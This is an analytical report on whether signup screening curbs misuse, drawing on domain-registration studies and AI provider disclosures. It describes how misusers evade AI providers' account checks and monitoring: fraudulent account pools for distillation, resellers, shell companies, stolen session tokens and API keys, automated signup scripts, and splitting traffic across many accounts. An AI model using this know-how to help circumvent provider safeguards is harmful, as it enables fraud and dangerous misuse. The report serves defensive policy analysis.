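A misuser can open some AI accounts early and keep them in reserve. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Okta lists "aging accounts to appear legitimate" among the reasons people create fake accounts. The provider learns nothing new from a dormant account after signup, and the account's age may count in its favour once its owner starts using it.

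### Borrowing or buying an identity

A misuser can get past an ID check by getting someone else to complete it. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that automated signups on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks, and kept the verified accounts for later. The group also sent victims to imitation verification sites. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the criminals then took over the verified session. In such a case, the document is authentic and the face matches it, so the check correctly verifies the victim, but the criminals control the session. Anthropic doesn't report that the group opened Claude accounts this way.

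Companies can acquire new identities too. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company that had no obvious connection to it and resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. MiniMax probably did this to collect the exchanges for training. Checking the shell company's registration could have confirmed that it existed without revealing who was behind it.

A ban may not keep someone out for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts connected to a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The platform's operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Some of the platform's users were planning research that could make a virus more dangerous, though Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm.

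Buying an account is less reliable. Okta contacted a seller who offered a newly created account at the AI video service and claimed it would last longer than a hacked one. The seller provided a username and password, but the account didn't have the promised paid membership. Fraud by sellers makes evasion more expensive for buyers and costs the provider nothing.

### Using what someone else registered

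Criminals can get a web address without registering a domain. They can break into someone else's website or use a free service that hands out subdomains, which are names added in front of a registered domain, as in quickparcel.example.pl. The owner of a domain can create subdomains at any time without telling the registry, so a criminal who does register a domain can choose an unremarkable name and add the courier's name later.

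Putting a company's name in a subdomain defeats the part of BadDomains that looks for abused trademarks, because the registry receives only the registered domain, such as example.pl. Seweryn and colleagues found that the share of .pl entries on CERT Polska's phishing list that had no subdomain fell from 50.51% in the original test period to 28.11% in the first months of live use. In response, they began labeling domains as phishing when a campaign used the same company's name as a subdomain of several different domains, which added 131 examples.

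Phishing in .pl was falling overall, so the change in shares doesn't mean that phishing on .pl subdomains increased. According to the published figures, daily entries without a subdomain, which are the easiest for a registry to see, fell by roughly 87%, while those with one fell by about 65%.

For AI accounts, the equivalent is stealing access from a customer. A developer's secret API key works for anyone who has it. A session token is the stored code that keeps a user signed in. Kirk explains that someone who copies a valid token can get into the account without a password or a multi-factor check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

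Kirk's team examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released in August 2026. The data contained thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys. Later that month, criminals used stolen sessions to run up usage on Claude accounts. Anthropic signed out the affected sessions and removed saved payment methods, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections*. The OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026) adds that Anthropic was refunding the users.

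Some thieves want an account for more than free usage. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media organisations. The month-long campaign ran entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and the attacker mixed malicious requests in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic points out that a stolen key provides cover because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

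A signup predictor would have been correct to give those owners low risk scores. If the provider later bans a stolen account and adds it to the training data, the predictor will learn to treat an honest customer's details as a sign of misuse.

### One signup, many users

When someone resells access to an account, the person using the model is not the person who signed up, even if nobody has stolen anything. Anthropic investigated an account that someone had used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had used Claude to write the whole application in about an hour.

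The account showed some early warning signs. The reseller had created it from a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and had logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. A predictor might well have flagged the account based on the reseller's behavior, but Anthropic could not have used that flag to distinguish the customer planning work with live viruses from customers with ordinary tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

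Some people have used Claude without knowing it. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. One user, who Anthropic thinks is probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. This user had not tried to evade Anthropic's checks and had no reason to think they applied.

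Some misuse comes through other people's registrations, which limits the recall of any predictor applied at signup. In the phishing survey mentioned earlier, criminals had registered about two-thirds of the blocklisted domains themselves. A predictor that caught 70% of those would catch about 46% of the total (0.70 × 0.66). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the share of misuse that comes through stolen or resold accounts, so the limit for AI is unknown.

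### What evasion costs

Signup checks can still be worthwhile if evading them takes a lot of money or effort, and even small amounts seem to matter to people who need many domains. In a statistical comparison of registrars and top-level domains, Nosyk and colleagues found that each dollar off the registration price was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and strict registration restrictions with 63% fewer. Registrars whose customers could automate registration or account creation had about five times as many malicious domains as those without this feature. These are correlations, and some of the abuse may have moved to other registrars or top-level domains, but they are consistent with bulk abusers seeking cheap, quick registration.

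Getting past signup checks also takes labour. The .eu campaigns were "only partially automated", so every extra step took someone's time. AI accounts may be easier to automate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a group linked to China tried to use a public script for opening premium AI accounts. The script is supposed to handle the whole process, including the puzzles meant to stop bots and the codes sent by text message.

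Resellers reduce the cost further by spreading it across several customers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, because the same proxy networks served several companies. According to Okta, some resellers undercut official prices by collecting the free credits that cloud platforms give to new customers. Each new account makes these resellers money, so a provider could make evasion less attractive by offering fewer free credits.

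A fee deters people less when they expect to gain more. The criminal group that automated identity checks had demanded at least $1.5 million from one of its victims, so the price of a few accounts would hardly have mattered to it. The group also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says they all failed, which suggests that tight restrictions can work when very few people need access.

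The evidence on individual signals is uneven:

| Signal | Cost of faking it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address | Very low | The c_15 buyers generated 98 registrants |
| Email address | Very low | Disposable addresses are common in bulk signups |
| Network address | Low | Residential proxies are widely available, though some bots still reuse addresses |
| Bot puzzle or texted code | Probably low | Commercial services solve the puzzles, and a public script claims to handle both |
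| Payment method | Moderate, especially in bulk | Misusers have stolen and virtual cards, but shared payment methods helped expose DeepSeek's accounts |
| ID and selfie | Higher | Criminals have got past such checks at other services, partly by using victims |
| Passkey | Possibly high in bulk | Okta has not seen one in a signup fraud campaign |
| Professional or business history | Probably high | Little direct evidence |

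A passkey is a sign-in secret stored on the user's device. Okta argues that requiring one at signup would make bulk fraud uneconomic, but accepts that a determined person could still open an account. Okta sells passkey support, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Few of the services that fraudsters target require passkeys, which may be why fraudsters haven't used them.

Professional history is probably the hardest signal to fake. But a thief who takes over an established customer's account gets that history, along with the verified identity and working payment card. Thieves may therefore gain the most by stealing accounts from the customers who look safest at signup.

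## Does screening reduce abuse or move it elsewhere?

Screening can drive abusers away from the company that does it, but they may carry on elsewhere. In the best-documented case, spammers abandoned one country's top-level domain within days, but total spam didn't fall. Later evidence is harder to interpret, mostly because researchers can rarely see what the same abusers did next.

### From .cn to .ru

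For much of 2007 and 2008, anyone could buy a .cn name for one yuan (at most about $0.15) with very little paperwork. Spammers bought these names in bulk and discarded them as blocklists caught up. In December 2009 the Chinese registry, CNNIC, began requiring paper documents and limited registrations by individuals and through foreign registrars. According to Krebs on Security (2010), applicants had to submit a business licence and an identity card. The lowest price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10, which raised the price of a thousand names from at most about $150 to about $10,000.

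Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, measured how spammers responded to the change. They combined three collections of spam with a blocklist and looked up the registration dates of 1,000 advertised domains. Within days, spammers had almost stopped registering new .cn domains. They switched to .ru, and from mid-January 2010 they were registering names there about as fast as they had under .cn.

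Spammers kept advertising .cn names for another six weeks, apparently using up those they had bought before the rules took effect. Then, within a single week in late January, they switched to .ru names. The total volume of spam stayed the same.

Screening would have looked like a success in CNNIC's own records, since spammers had stopped buying its names. But they had only switched to names from other registries, and people still received their spam.

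Even the fall in .cn may not be entirely due to the policy. Much of the drop in registrations came before CNNIC announced the rules on 11 December, and Liu and colleagues suggest that some spammers had inside knowledge. It is also unclear whether the price or the paperwork mattered more, because both changed at about the same time.

Russia soon introduced a rule that provided a partial test of paperwork requirements. From 1 April 2010, applicants for a .ru name had to provide a copy of a passport or legal registration papers. Gary Warner, who studied spam at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Krebs on Security that he looked forward to a similar exodus from Russia.

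If spammers moved elsewhere after China tightened its domain registration rules, far from all of them did. Prince (2010), in *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*, reports that .ru names made up a third of the unique domains the security company M86 found in spam that August, more than any other top-level domain. One Russian registrar let customers register up to 600 names at once. M86's Bradley Anstis said the main problem was enforcement, not the rules.

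There is no matching measurement from before April to compare with M86's figure, so the Russian rule may have had some effect. But a document requirement evidently doesn't drive spammers out if registrars can still sell them names by the hundred.

### Taking names away from pharmacies

Liu and colleagues' second case involved takedowns instead of signup rules. eNom, one of the largest registrars, had a reputation for ignoring complaints about illegal online pharmacies. In September 2010 it agreed to let LegitScript, a company that verifies online pharmacies, identify customers who were breaking US law. eNom then put their domains on hold, so the domains stopped working.

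The researchers identified 14,286 .com names that spammers had used to advertise online pharmacies, of which 1,223 were registered through eNom. By late January 2011, these had met different fates:

| What happened | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| eNom put the name on hold | 825 | 67% |
| The name stayed active | 190 | 16% |
| The owner moved it to another registrar | 151 | 12% |
| The name had otherwise left .com | 57 | 5% |

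One pharmacy marketing programme, RX-Promotion, moved 100 domain names to another registrar over three days in October, probably to save them from the next round of holds.

At eNom, 72% of the names disappeared from .com before they were due to expire, counting those on hold, compared with about 47% at other registrars. The comparison is rough, but if eNom's names would otherwise have disappeared at the same rate as the rest, the agreement removed about 310 extra names, or 2% of all the pharmacy names in the study. The effect may have been larger, because eNom had previously done so little about complaints.

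When eNom took down domains, most of the spammers lost names they had paid for, whereas the .cn rules had let them keep the names they had already bought and use them up. But eNom carried out most of the takedowns on 22 December, and the researchers had collected the spam in September and October. An earlier study of one spam network found that domains stayed in use for less than six days on average, so the spammers had probably finished using many of the names before eNom took them down.

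Liu and colleagues concluded that neither intervention had appreciably reduced spammers' overall activity. They thought that raising the minimum price of domains everywhere would probably hold spammers back, though every other buyer would also pay more, and that raising it in only one place would do little.

### Phishing leaves .pl

Something similar may have happened more recently in Poland. Seweryn and colleagues compared the period in which they tested BadDomains with its first months of live use, about a year later. The share of .pl names on CERT Polska's phishing list fell from 14.37% to 3.22%, while the average number of domains added to the list each day rose by 6.20%.

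Of every 100 daily additions in the first period, about 14 were .pl names and 86 were not. On the same scale, the second period had about 3 .pl names and 103 others. Phishing in .pl fell by about three-quarters, while phishing from other top-level domains grew by about 20%.

Phishing in .pl peaked in December 2023 and began to fall almost a year before BadDomains went live, so the system did not start the decline. The researchers say they can't determine the exact reasons, but suggest that phishers may have found other top-level domains cheaper to operate in, because CERT Polska publishes its list and works closely with the .pl registry. If so, years of prompt blocking might have made .pl unattractive without any prediction at signup.

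The rise in other top-level domains doesn't prove displacement either, because phishing was growing worldwide. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) found that the number of domain names used in phishing rose 38% in a year, to over 1.5 million. Some of the growth on the Polish list would probably have happened even if nobody had left .pl.

### Comparing one registrar with another

In the INFERMAL study, Nosyk and colleagues took another approach, comparing many registrars to see which practices go with less abuse. They started with 534,000 phishing addresses that had appeared on three lists between August 2023 and January 2024 and narrowed them down to 14,474 domains that criminals had probably registered themselves. To qualify, a domain had to be listed within 90 days of registration and suspended within the following month.

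The researchers took prices from a commercial service and tested many of the registrars' checks by hand. For example, they tried to open accounts with phone numbers that were too long and put domain names such as facebook-login-page in the shopping cart. Two of the 31 registrars refused names containing brands. Another sold such names and suggested an advertising line for a "secure and official" Facebook login page.

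Their main analysis compares 1,066 pairs of a registrar and a top-level domain. One such pair, NameSilo and .top, accounted for 1,807 of the phishing domains. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are very uneven. It fits an equation of this form:

log(expected number of malicious domains) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a price or practice, and each b measures how strongly it is associated with abuse when the others stay the same. Because the left side is a logarithm, e^b is a multiplier on the number of malicious domains. Checking a customer's email address or phone number before the purchase has a b of −1.21, and e^−1.21 is about 0.30, so these checks are associated with 70% fewer malicious domains.

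| Practice or price | b | Malicious domains |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can automate registration or account creation (API access) | 1.61 | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 0.63 | 88% more |
| Each dollar of discount | 0.40 | 49% more |
| Registrar accepts cryptocurrency | 0.26 | 30% more |
| Each dollar on the price | −0.07 | 6.6% more for each dollar less |
| Restrictions on who may register | −1.01 | 63% fewer |
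| Email or phone check before purchase | −1.21 | 70% fewer |
| Registrar accepts bank transfers | −1.34 | 74% fewer |
| Free security certificates | −1.67 | 81% fewer |

The study's abstract links the 49% figure to each dollar off registration fees, but in the regression that figure is for promotional discounts. A dollar off the price itself is associated with only 6.6% more malicious domains. Nosyk's Internet Society article, *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, reports the two figures separately.

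Quick suspension, by contrast, had almost no relationship with the number of malicious domains. The researchers think this is because even a brief attack can collect enough passwords to be worthwhile. If so, conditions at signup would matter more than later takedowns when a phisher chooses a registrar.

Not all of these figures can reflect cause and effect. Free security certificates have the strongest association with less abuse, yet if anything they ought to help phishers, because they make a fake site look more trustworthy. Registrars that offer them probably differ from the others in some way the study didn't measure, and size is a likely candidate. The regression uses the number of malicious domains without adjusting for how many domains a registrar sells, so a practice common among small registrars can appear to reduce abuse.

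A second analysis gives some reason to suspect this. It compares malicious domains with a sample of legitimate ones, weighted by each registrar's share of the market. Restrictions on who may register were still associated with about 19% lower odds that a domain was malicious, but email and phone checks made no clear difference. The analysis may have missed a benefit from these checks, because it covered only 38 registrars and gave each its own baseline, which makes a registrar-wide practice hard to assess. Even so, the 70% figure calls for more caution than the 63% figure.

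Even if the 63% were entirely due to the restrictions, it wouldn't show that they had reduced phishing. Imagine two registrars that each have 100 malicious domains. One then introduces strict rules:

| | Strict registrar | Lax registrar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After, if abusers give up | 37 | 100 | 137 |
| After, if abusers move | 54 | 146 | 200 |

In both outcomes, the strict registrar ends up with 63% fewer malicious domains than the lax one. A researcher who compares the two registrars afterwards will get the same result whether phishing has fallen by almost a third or not at all. Displacement also makes the rules look more effective, because it adds abuse to the registrar used for comparison.

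### The net effect

To judge screening by what it does for everyone, and not only for the company that screens, the useful measure is its net effect:

net effect = abuse prevented at the provider that screens − abuse that moves elsewhere because of it

In the example above, if abusers give up, the net effect is 63 − 0 = 63 domains. If they all move to the lax registrar, the net effect is 46 − 46 = 0. If the strict registrar loses 46 malicious domains and half of them reappear at the lax one, the net effect is 46 − 23 = 23. The strict registrar gets fewer complaints in all three cases, so a company can have good reasons to screen even if the public gains nothing.

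For .cn, screening had a net effect of about zero on the volume of spam. For .pl, the net effect depends on how much phishing from other top-level domains would have grown anyway. Suppose that phishing in .pl would have stayed level without screening, so that about 11 of every 100 daily additions disappeared from .pl. If phishing elsewhere would have grown by 20% anyway, none of it moved from .pl, and the net reduction is 11 per 100. If it would have grown by only 7%, all 11 moved, and the net reduction is zero. The worldwide rise of 38% makes growth of 20% plausible, but CERT Polska's list covers phishing aimed at people in Poland, which may have grown more slowly.

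Counting domains or accounts also treats all abuse as equally harmful. If people in Poland trust a .pl address more than an unfamiliar one, a phisher who has to use another top-level domain may deceive fewer people. Displacement can then reduce harm even when the number of phishing domains stays the same.

### Where AI misusers can go

If one AI provider turns someone away, that person can open an account with a competitor, buy access from a reseller, or download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without an account at its developer. In autumn 2026, one attacker's choice of tools showed how many substitutes were available.

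Between late September and early October, someone broke into several South Korean financial institutions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's files in folders open to anyone on the internet and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese penetration-testing program that relies on a language model to look for weaknesses in a network and try to exploit them.

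According to CrowdStrike findings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, which the attacker probably accessed through a reseller. The attacker used Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for further work.

Several headlines and reports also mentioned Anthropic. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), for example, reported that the suspect used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But Claude Code can work with other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny points out that at least some of the attacker's sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. If Anthropic had refused this person an account, those sessions would still have had access to a model.

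The attacker therefore had access to models from at least three developers and could use two of them in the same program. Spammers who left .cn had to find new registrars and learn their prices and rules, but an attacker with this setup may need little more than a new key and a changed setting to switch models. The case doesn't show that a signup check made the attacker switch.

In *Papers at the Front Door*, Avis (2026) argues that a register of AI users' identities would have done no better at finding the suspect, who left the evidence in the open. That is probably true of this investigation, but most attackers are presumably more careful. Identity checks are also meant to prevent attacks, but DeepSeek's own checks could have identified only the reseller.

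The case fits a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking programs such as ARTEX, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability.

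This rise isn't evidence that stricter providers drove attackers to other services. It began in September, before Anthropic introduced its three tiers of access for security work on 6 October, and the NCSC attributes it to the tools having become cheap and easy to get. But the rise suggests that many attackers don't need the strongest models. Keeping them off a frontier service will prevent few attacks, because a cheaper model can do the same job.

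### How much the gap between models matters

Screening at a frontier provider has a larger net effect when the substitutes are worse. Suppose that signup checks turn away 60 people who would each have caused serious harm with the provider's best model, and that 45 of them switch to an open-weight model. The result depends on how often they succeed with it:

| Success rate with the open-weight model | Harm prevented at the provider | Harm that moves | Net effect |
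|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 50% | 60 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| 10% | 60 | 4.5 | 55.5 |

The first row is probably the closest match for the break-ins the NCSC describes. The last row would fit a task that only the strongest models can help with. Some misusers clearly think such tasks exist, since the criminal group Anthropic described went to considerable trouble to reach an unreleased Claude model. Distillation also yields much less from a weaker model.

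The gap doesn't last, however. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, and the delay may vary with the kind of misuse. If a frontier model acquires a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July, signup screening can withhold that ability for six months at most. That time could be useful if software companies spend it fixing the weaknesses the new model can find. After July, a misuser no longer needs the frontier provider for that ability, and screening is worthwhile only for abilities that newer models have gained since then.

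Displacement to open-weight models also prevents providers from noticing dangerous requests, because someone who runs a model on their own computer sends no requests to a provider. Use-time monitoring displaces people too, because a banned user can switch to the same substitutes. But by then the provider has seen what the user was trying to do, and it may be able to warn the intended victim or inform other companies. If it turns the same person away at signup, it learns only the details on the form, which may be false.

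If all frontier providers screened equally strictly, misusers would gain nothing by moving between them. This would be the AI equivalent of the worldwide minimum price that Liu and colleagues considered for domains. Misusers could still turn to open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once people have downloaded them. Large models need expensive hardware, though, so many people will rent access from a company that runs one, as the attacker in South Korea apparently did. Those companies could screen their customers, but unauthorised resellers probably wouldn't.

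## Does the evidence from domains apply to AI accounts?

The evidence from domains applies fairly well to AI misuse that requires many accounts, but poorly to misuse that requires only one. A company that opens thousands of accounts to copy a model leaves much the same traces as a spammer who buys thousands of domains. Someone who opens one account to plan an attack may leave nothing unusual at signup, so the provider has to rely on what that person asks the model to do.

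### Comparing a domain with an AI account

The number of accounts a misuser needs determines how much trouble a signup check can cause. Suppose a check blocks a share r of a misuser's attempts, and each attempt has the same chance as the last. To end up with n working accounts, the misuser has to make, on average:

attempts = n ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 70%, which was PREDATOR's recall in tests, a misuser needs about 3,333 attempts on average to get 1,000 accounts and 3.3 to get one. The bulk misuser therefore has to find more than 2,300 extra sets of contact and payment details, and each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to connect the others. Someone who wants one account only has to try about two more times, and even that estimate is probably too high, because PREDATOR is aimed mainly at people who buy in bulk.

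Spammers keep needing new domains because anyone who receives their messages can see the domain and report it. But someone who receives a scam message can't tell which ChatGPT account helped to write it, so no public blocklist will include the account, and the scammer can keep using it until OpenAI notices. Misuse that reaches thousands of victims therefore doesn't always require thousands of accounts.

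For the same reason, nearly all the labels have to come from the provider. They can arrive faster than labels for domains, since an automatic filter can flag a dangerous request within seconds, while blocklists often take days to flag a domain. But the provider's labels are private, so nobody outside Anthropic can test a predictor against its bans the way researchers can test a domain predictor against a blocklist. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities, which is about as close as AI companies have come to a shared blocklist.

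Labels for AI accounts are also harder to agree on than labels for domains. An analyst who finds a fake bank login page can be fairly sure it is phishing, but the same AI request can come from an honest user or a misuser. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, because labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic complained that three companies had used fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. In a case like this, how someone opened an account may be clearer evidence of wrongdoing than any single prompt.

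One malicious user can do far more harm with an AI model than with a domain. A phishing domain collects a limited number of passwords, so a registry that stops 70% of phishing domains probably prevents much of the harm, leaving displacement aside. Suppose ten people each want a model's help with a biological weapon, and a signup check has an independent 70% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The check would still cut the expected number who get through from ten to three, which could matter a great deal, but it couldn't be the main safeguard.

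Finally, an AI provider can often observe misuse directly, while a registry usually has to wait for other people's reports. A signup score for AI accounts therefore has to improve on direct observation, which is a much better alternative than waiting for reports.

### Fake accounts on social platforms

Social platforms are a closer precedent than domain registries because, like AI providers, they can watch what an account does after signup. They have still found it worthwhile to screen new accounts.

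Ianus, the WeChat system that Yuan and colleagues built, relies on the same idea as PREDATOR, which their paper cites. It compares new accounts in pairs. Synchronisation features measure whether two accounts registered in matching ways, and anomaly features measure whether they registered in ways that are rare among ordinary users. Ianus uses the results to build a graph of connections between accounts. Fake accounts are densely connected to each other, while a legitimate user has few connections or none.

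For example, suppose 300 accounts register from one network within an hour, all with similar nicknames and the same outdated version of the app. If every pair looked alike, the graph would have 44,850 connections among them. A legitimate user who signed up from that network in the same hour might have little else in common with them. A fraudster who opened a single account would look just as isolated as the legitimate user, so no one could tell the two apart using the graph.

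Ianus's precision of over 96% at WeChat is less impressive than it sounds, because fake accounts were so common. Of the roughly 400,000 accounts it flagged in every million, about 384,000 were fake and 16,000 were legitimate. Even if it caught every fake, leaving 616,000 legitimate accounts in each million, including those 16,000, its false positive rate would be 2.6% and its likelihood ratio just under 40.

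Ianus probably didn't catch every fake. *Study of Wechat Sybil Detection* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar method on WeChat registrations and reported 96% precision but only 60% recall. If Ianus also had 60% recall, its likelihood ratio was about 14, compared with 200 for PREDATOR. With one misuser in every 10,000 signups, a likelihood ratio of 40 would give a precision of about 0.4%.

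*Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Xiao et al., 2015) scored whole groups of LinkedIn accounts instead of pairs. It grouped new accounts by network address and registration date, then examined the text users had typed, such as names, email addresses and employers. Some features described patterns within the group, such as whether all the email addresses combined letters and digits in the same way. Others compared the group with LinkedIn's whole user base, such as whether all its names were rare. These features can help separate accounts created by a script from those of, say, 40 new students at one university, who share a network but have an ordinary mix of names.

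The LinkedIn model scored groups of accounts because a single fake account may look legitimate at first, with a real-sounding name and a believable profile. The model had an AUC of 0.98 on held-out test data and 0.95 on data from outside the original sample. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious group scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like recall and the false positive rate, AUC doesn't depend on how rare malicious groups are, so a model with a high AUC can still have low precision. LinkedIn used the model to find more than 250,000 fake accounts.

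LinkedIn has since published much larger numbers. In the first half of 2019 it acted on 21.6 million fake accounts and stopped 19.5 million of them, or 90%, during registration, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Crackdown on Fake LinkedIn Profiles*. Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn stopped 11.9 million at registration in a later six-month period. Besedo's *Fake Accounts Are Getting Way More Common on LinkedIn (Data)* puts the number of fakes blocked in 2023 at about 120 million, two and a half times LinkedIn's user base in the EU. Besedo sells content moderation, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

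The 90% figure isn't recall, because it leaves out fakes that LinkedIn never found. It also counts attempts rather than people, so a fraudster who failed nine times and got an account on the tenth try would still give LinkedIn a 90% success rate.

Meta (2026) reports that it acted on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, yet it estimated that fakes still made up about 4% of daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. Facebook's researchers gave a similar share for monthly users in 2019. The share might have been far higher without screening, but screening has not eliminated fake accounts.

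Platforms have therefore built further detectors for the accounts that pass, such as the Facebook system described earlier. *On Detecting Growing-Up Behaviors of Malicious Accounts in Privacy-Centric Mobile Social Networks* (2021) studied WeChat accounts that behave normally for a while to build up credentials before doing anything malicious. A detector based on their behaviour found over 82% of them with 90% precision, in a dataset of about 440,000 accounts. Both companies could see how new accounts were behaving and did not rely on registration data alone.

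### Misuse that needs many accounts

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 are the clearest AI counterpart to bulk domain buying. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. They needed so many accounts because they wanted huge volumes of answers and because Anthropic kept banning them.

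Some of the evidence could have been available at signup. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, much as the .eu campaigns shared phone numbers. Anthropic also found that fraudulent accounts most often came through its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it has strengthened verification there. If those arrangements offered cheaper or easier access, the pattern matches what Nosyk and colleagues found for domains, where bigger discounts were associated with more abuse.

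But most of the evidence Anthropic describes using to identify the companies came from their use of its models. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, but the campaign involved over 13 million exchanges in all. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

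OpenAI has had similar trouble. According to Just Security, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

The comparison with domains fits scam networks less well. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. Its members typed some prompts themselves and also ran an automated chatbot.

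A chatbot lets one account hold conversations with many victims, so a large scam doesn't necessarily need many accounts. A scam group may have several accounts because it has several workers. At signup, those workers could look like the staff of a small office, sharing a network and perhaps a payment card. A request to translate a friendly message into Indonesian also looks innocent by itself. The fraud becomes clear when the provider reads enough of the conversation to see that the sender always ends up asking for money.

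Some groups reveal themselves in their prompts, which an AI company cannot see at signup. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts, apparently working to influence public opinion, that asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports. Those work reports revealed how the operators thought about avoiding exposure. The same accounts asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms.

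### Misuse that needs one account

The attacker who broke into South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 needed access to a few models, not thousands of accounts. Signup records would probably have pointed only to a reseller, and the methods were exposed because the attacker was careless with files. Monitoring might not have caught the attack either, because prompts about breaking into a network can look like those of someone hired to test its security, and a reseller's other traffic can hide them.

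Another intruder, the ChatGPT user whose email address had reportedly also been used for phishing, would have been easier to spot. A signup check with access to those reports might have flagged the account if the phishing came before the signup. This clue depended on the person reusing an address, which someone opening a single account has little reason to do.

In the biology case described earlier, the warning signs at signup pointed to a reseller and applied equally to all its customers. One customer was writing a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, and only the request itself distinguished that customer from the others. The customer finished in about an hour, so a monitor that took a day to raise an alarm would have been too late to stop the work.

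OpenAI's February 2026 report has a similar example from influence operations. One user described the tactics of a campaign whose targets included people in China and dissidents and critics around the world. OpenAI then searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of those tactics. The description gave OpenAI specific tactics to look for, which a name and an email address would not have done.

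### What a signup score adds to monitoring

If a provider already monitors use, the extra misusers that a signup score catches depend on how far the two methods overlap. Call the score's recall r, and call c the share of the misusers it flags whom monitoring would have caught anyway. The extra recall is then:

extra recall = r × (1 − c)

Suppose the score flags 700 of 1,000 misusers. If monitoring would have caught 80% of those 700, the score identifies 140 that monitoring would have missed. If the score mostly flags careless people, whom monitoring would catch 95% of the time, it identifies only 35. A provider that tests its signup predictor on accounts it has already banned can't tell which case applies, because monitoring caught many of those accounts. A better test would use cases that monitoring missed and someone else reported.

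A score can also help a provider catch an account sooner. Flagging an account on its first day can prevent hundreds of distillation exchanges, even if monitoring would have caught the account within a week. Early flagging helps less when a filter can block each dangerous request as it arrives, and even less when the request is obviously dangerous.

Signup data is probably most useful for connecting accounts that look harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a distillation prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but the pattern becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. To see the coordination, a provider has to link the accounts, and a shared card or a repeated email pattern can help.

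Misusers can hide from monitoring by sending fewer requests from each account, but they then need more accounts. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, which is more than 3,400 per account. When Moonshot was later found to be passing its own customers' requests to Claude, it had used 5,380 accounts for almost 300,000 requests, or about 56 per account. The purposes differed and the second figure covers only ten days, so this doesn't prove that Moonshot changed tactics. But 5,380 signups give a predictor plenty of data, even if a monitor can learn very little from an account that sends 56 ordinary requests.

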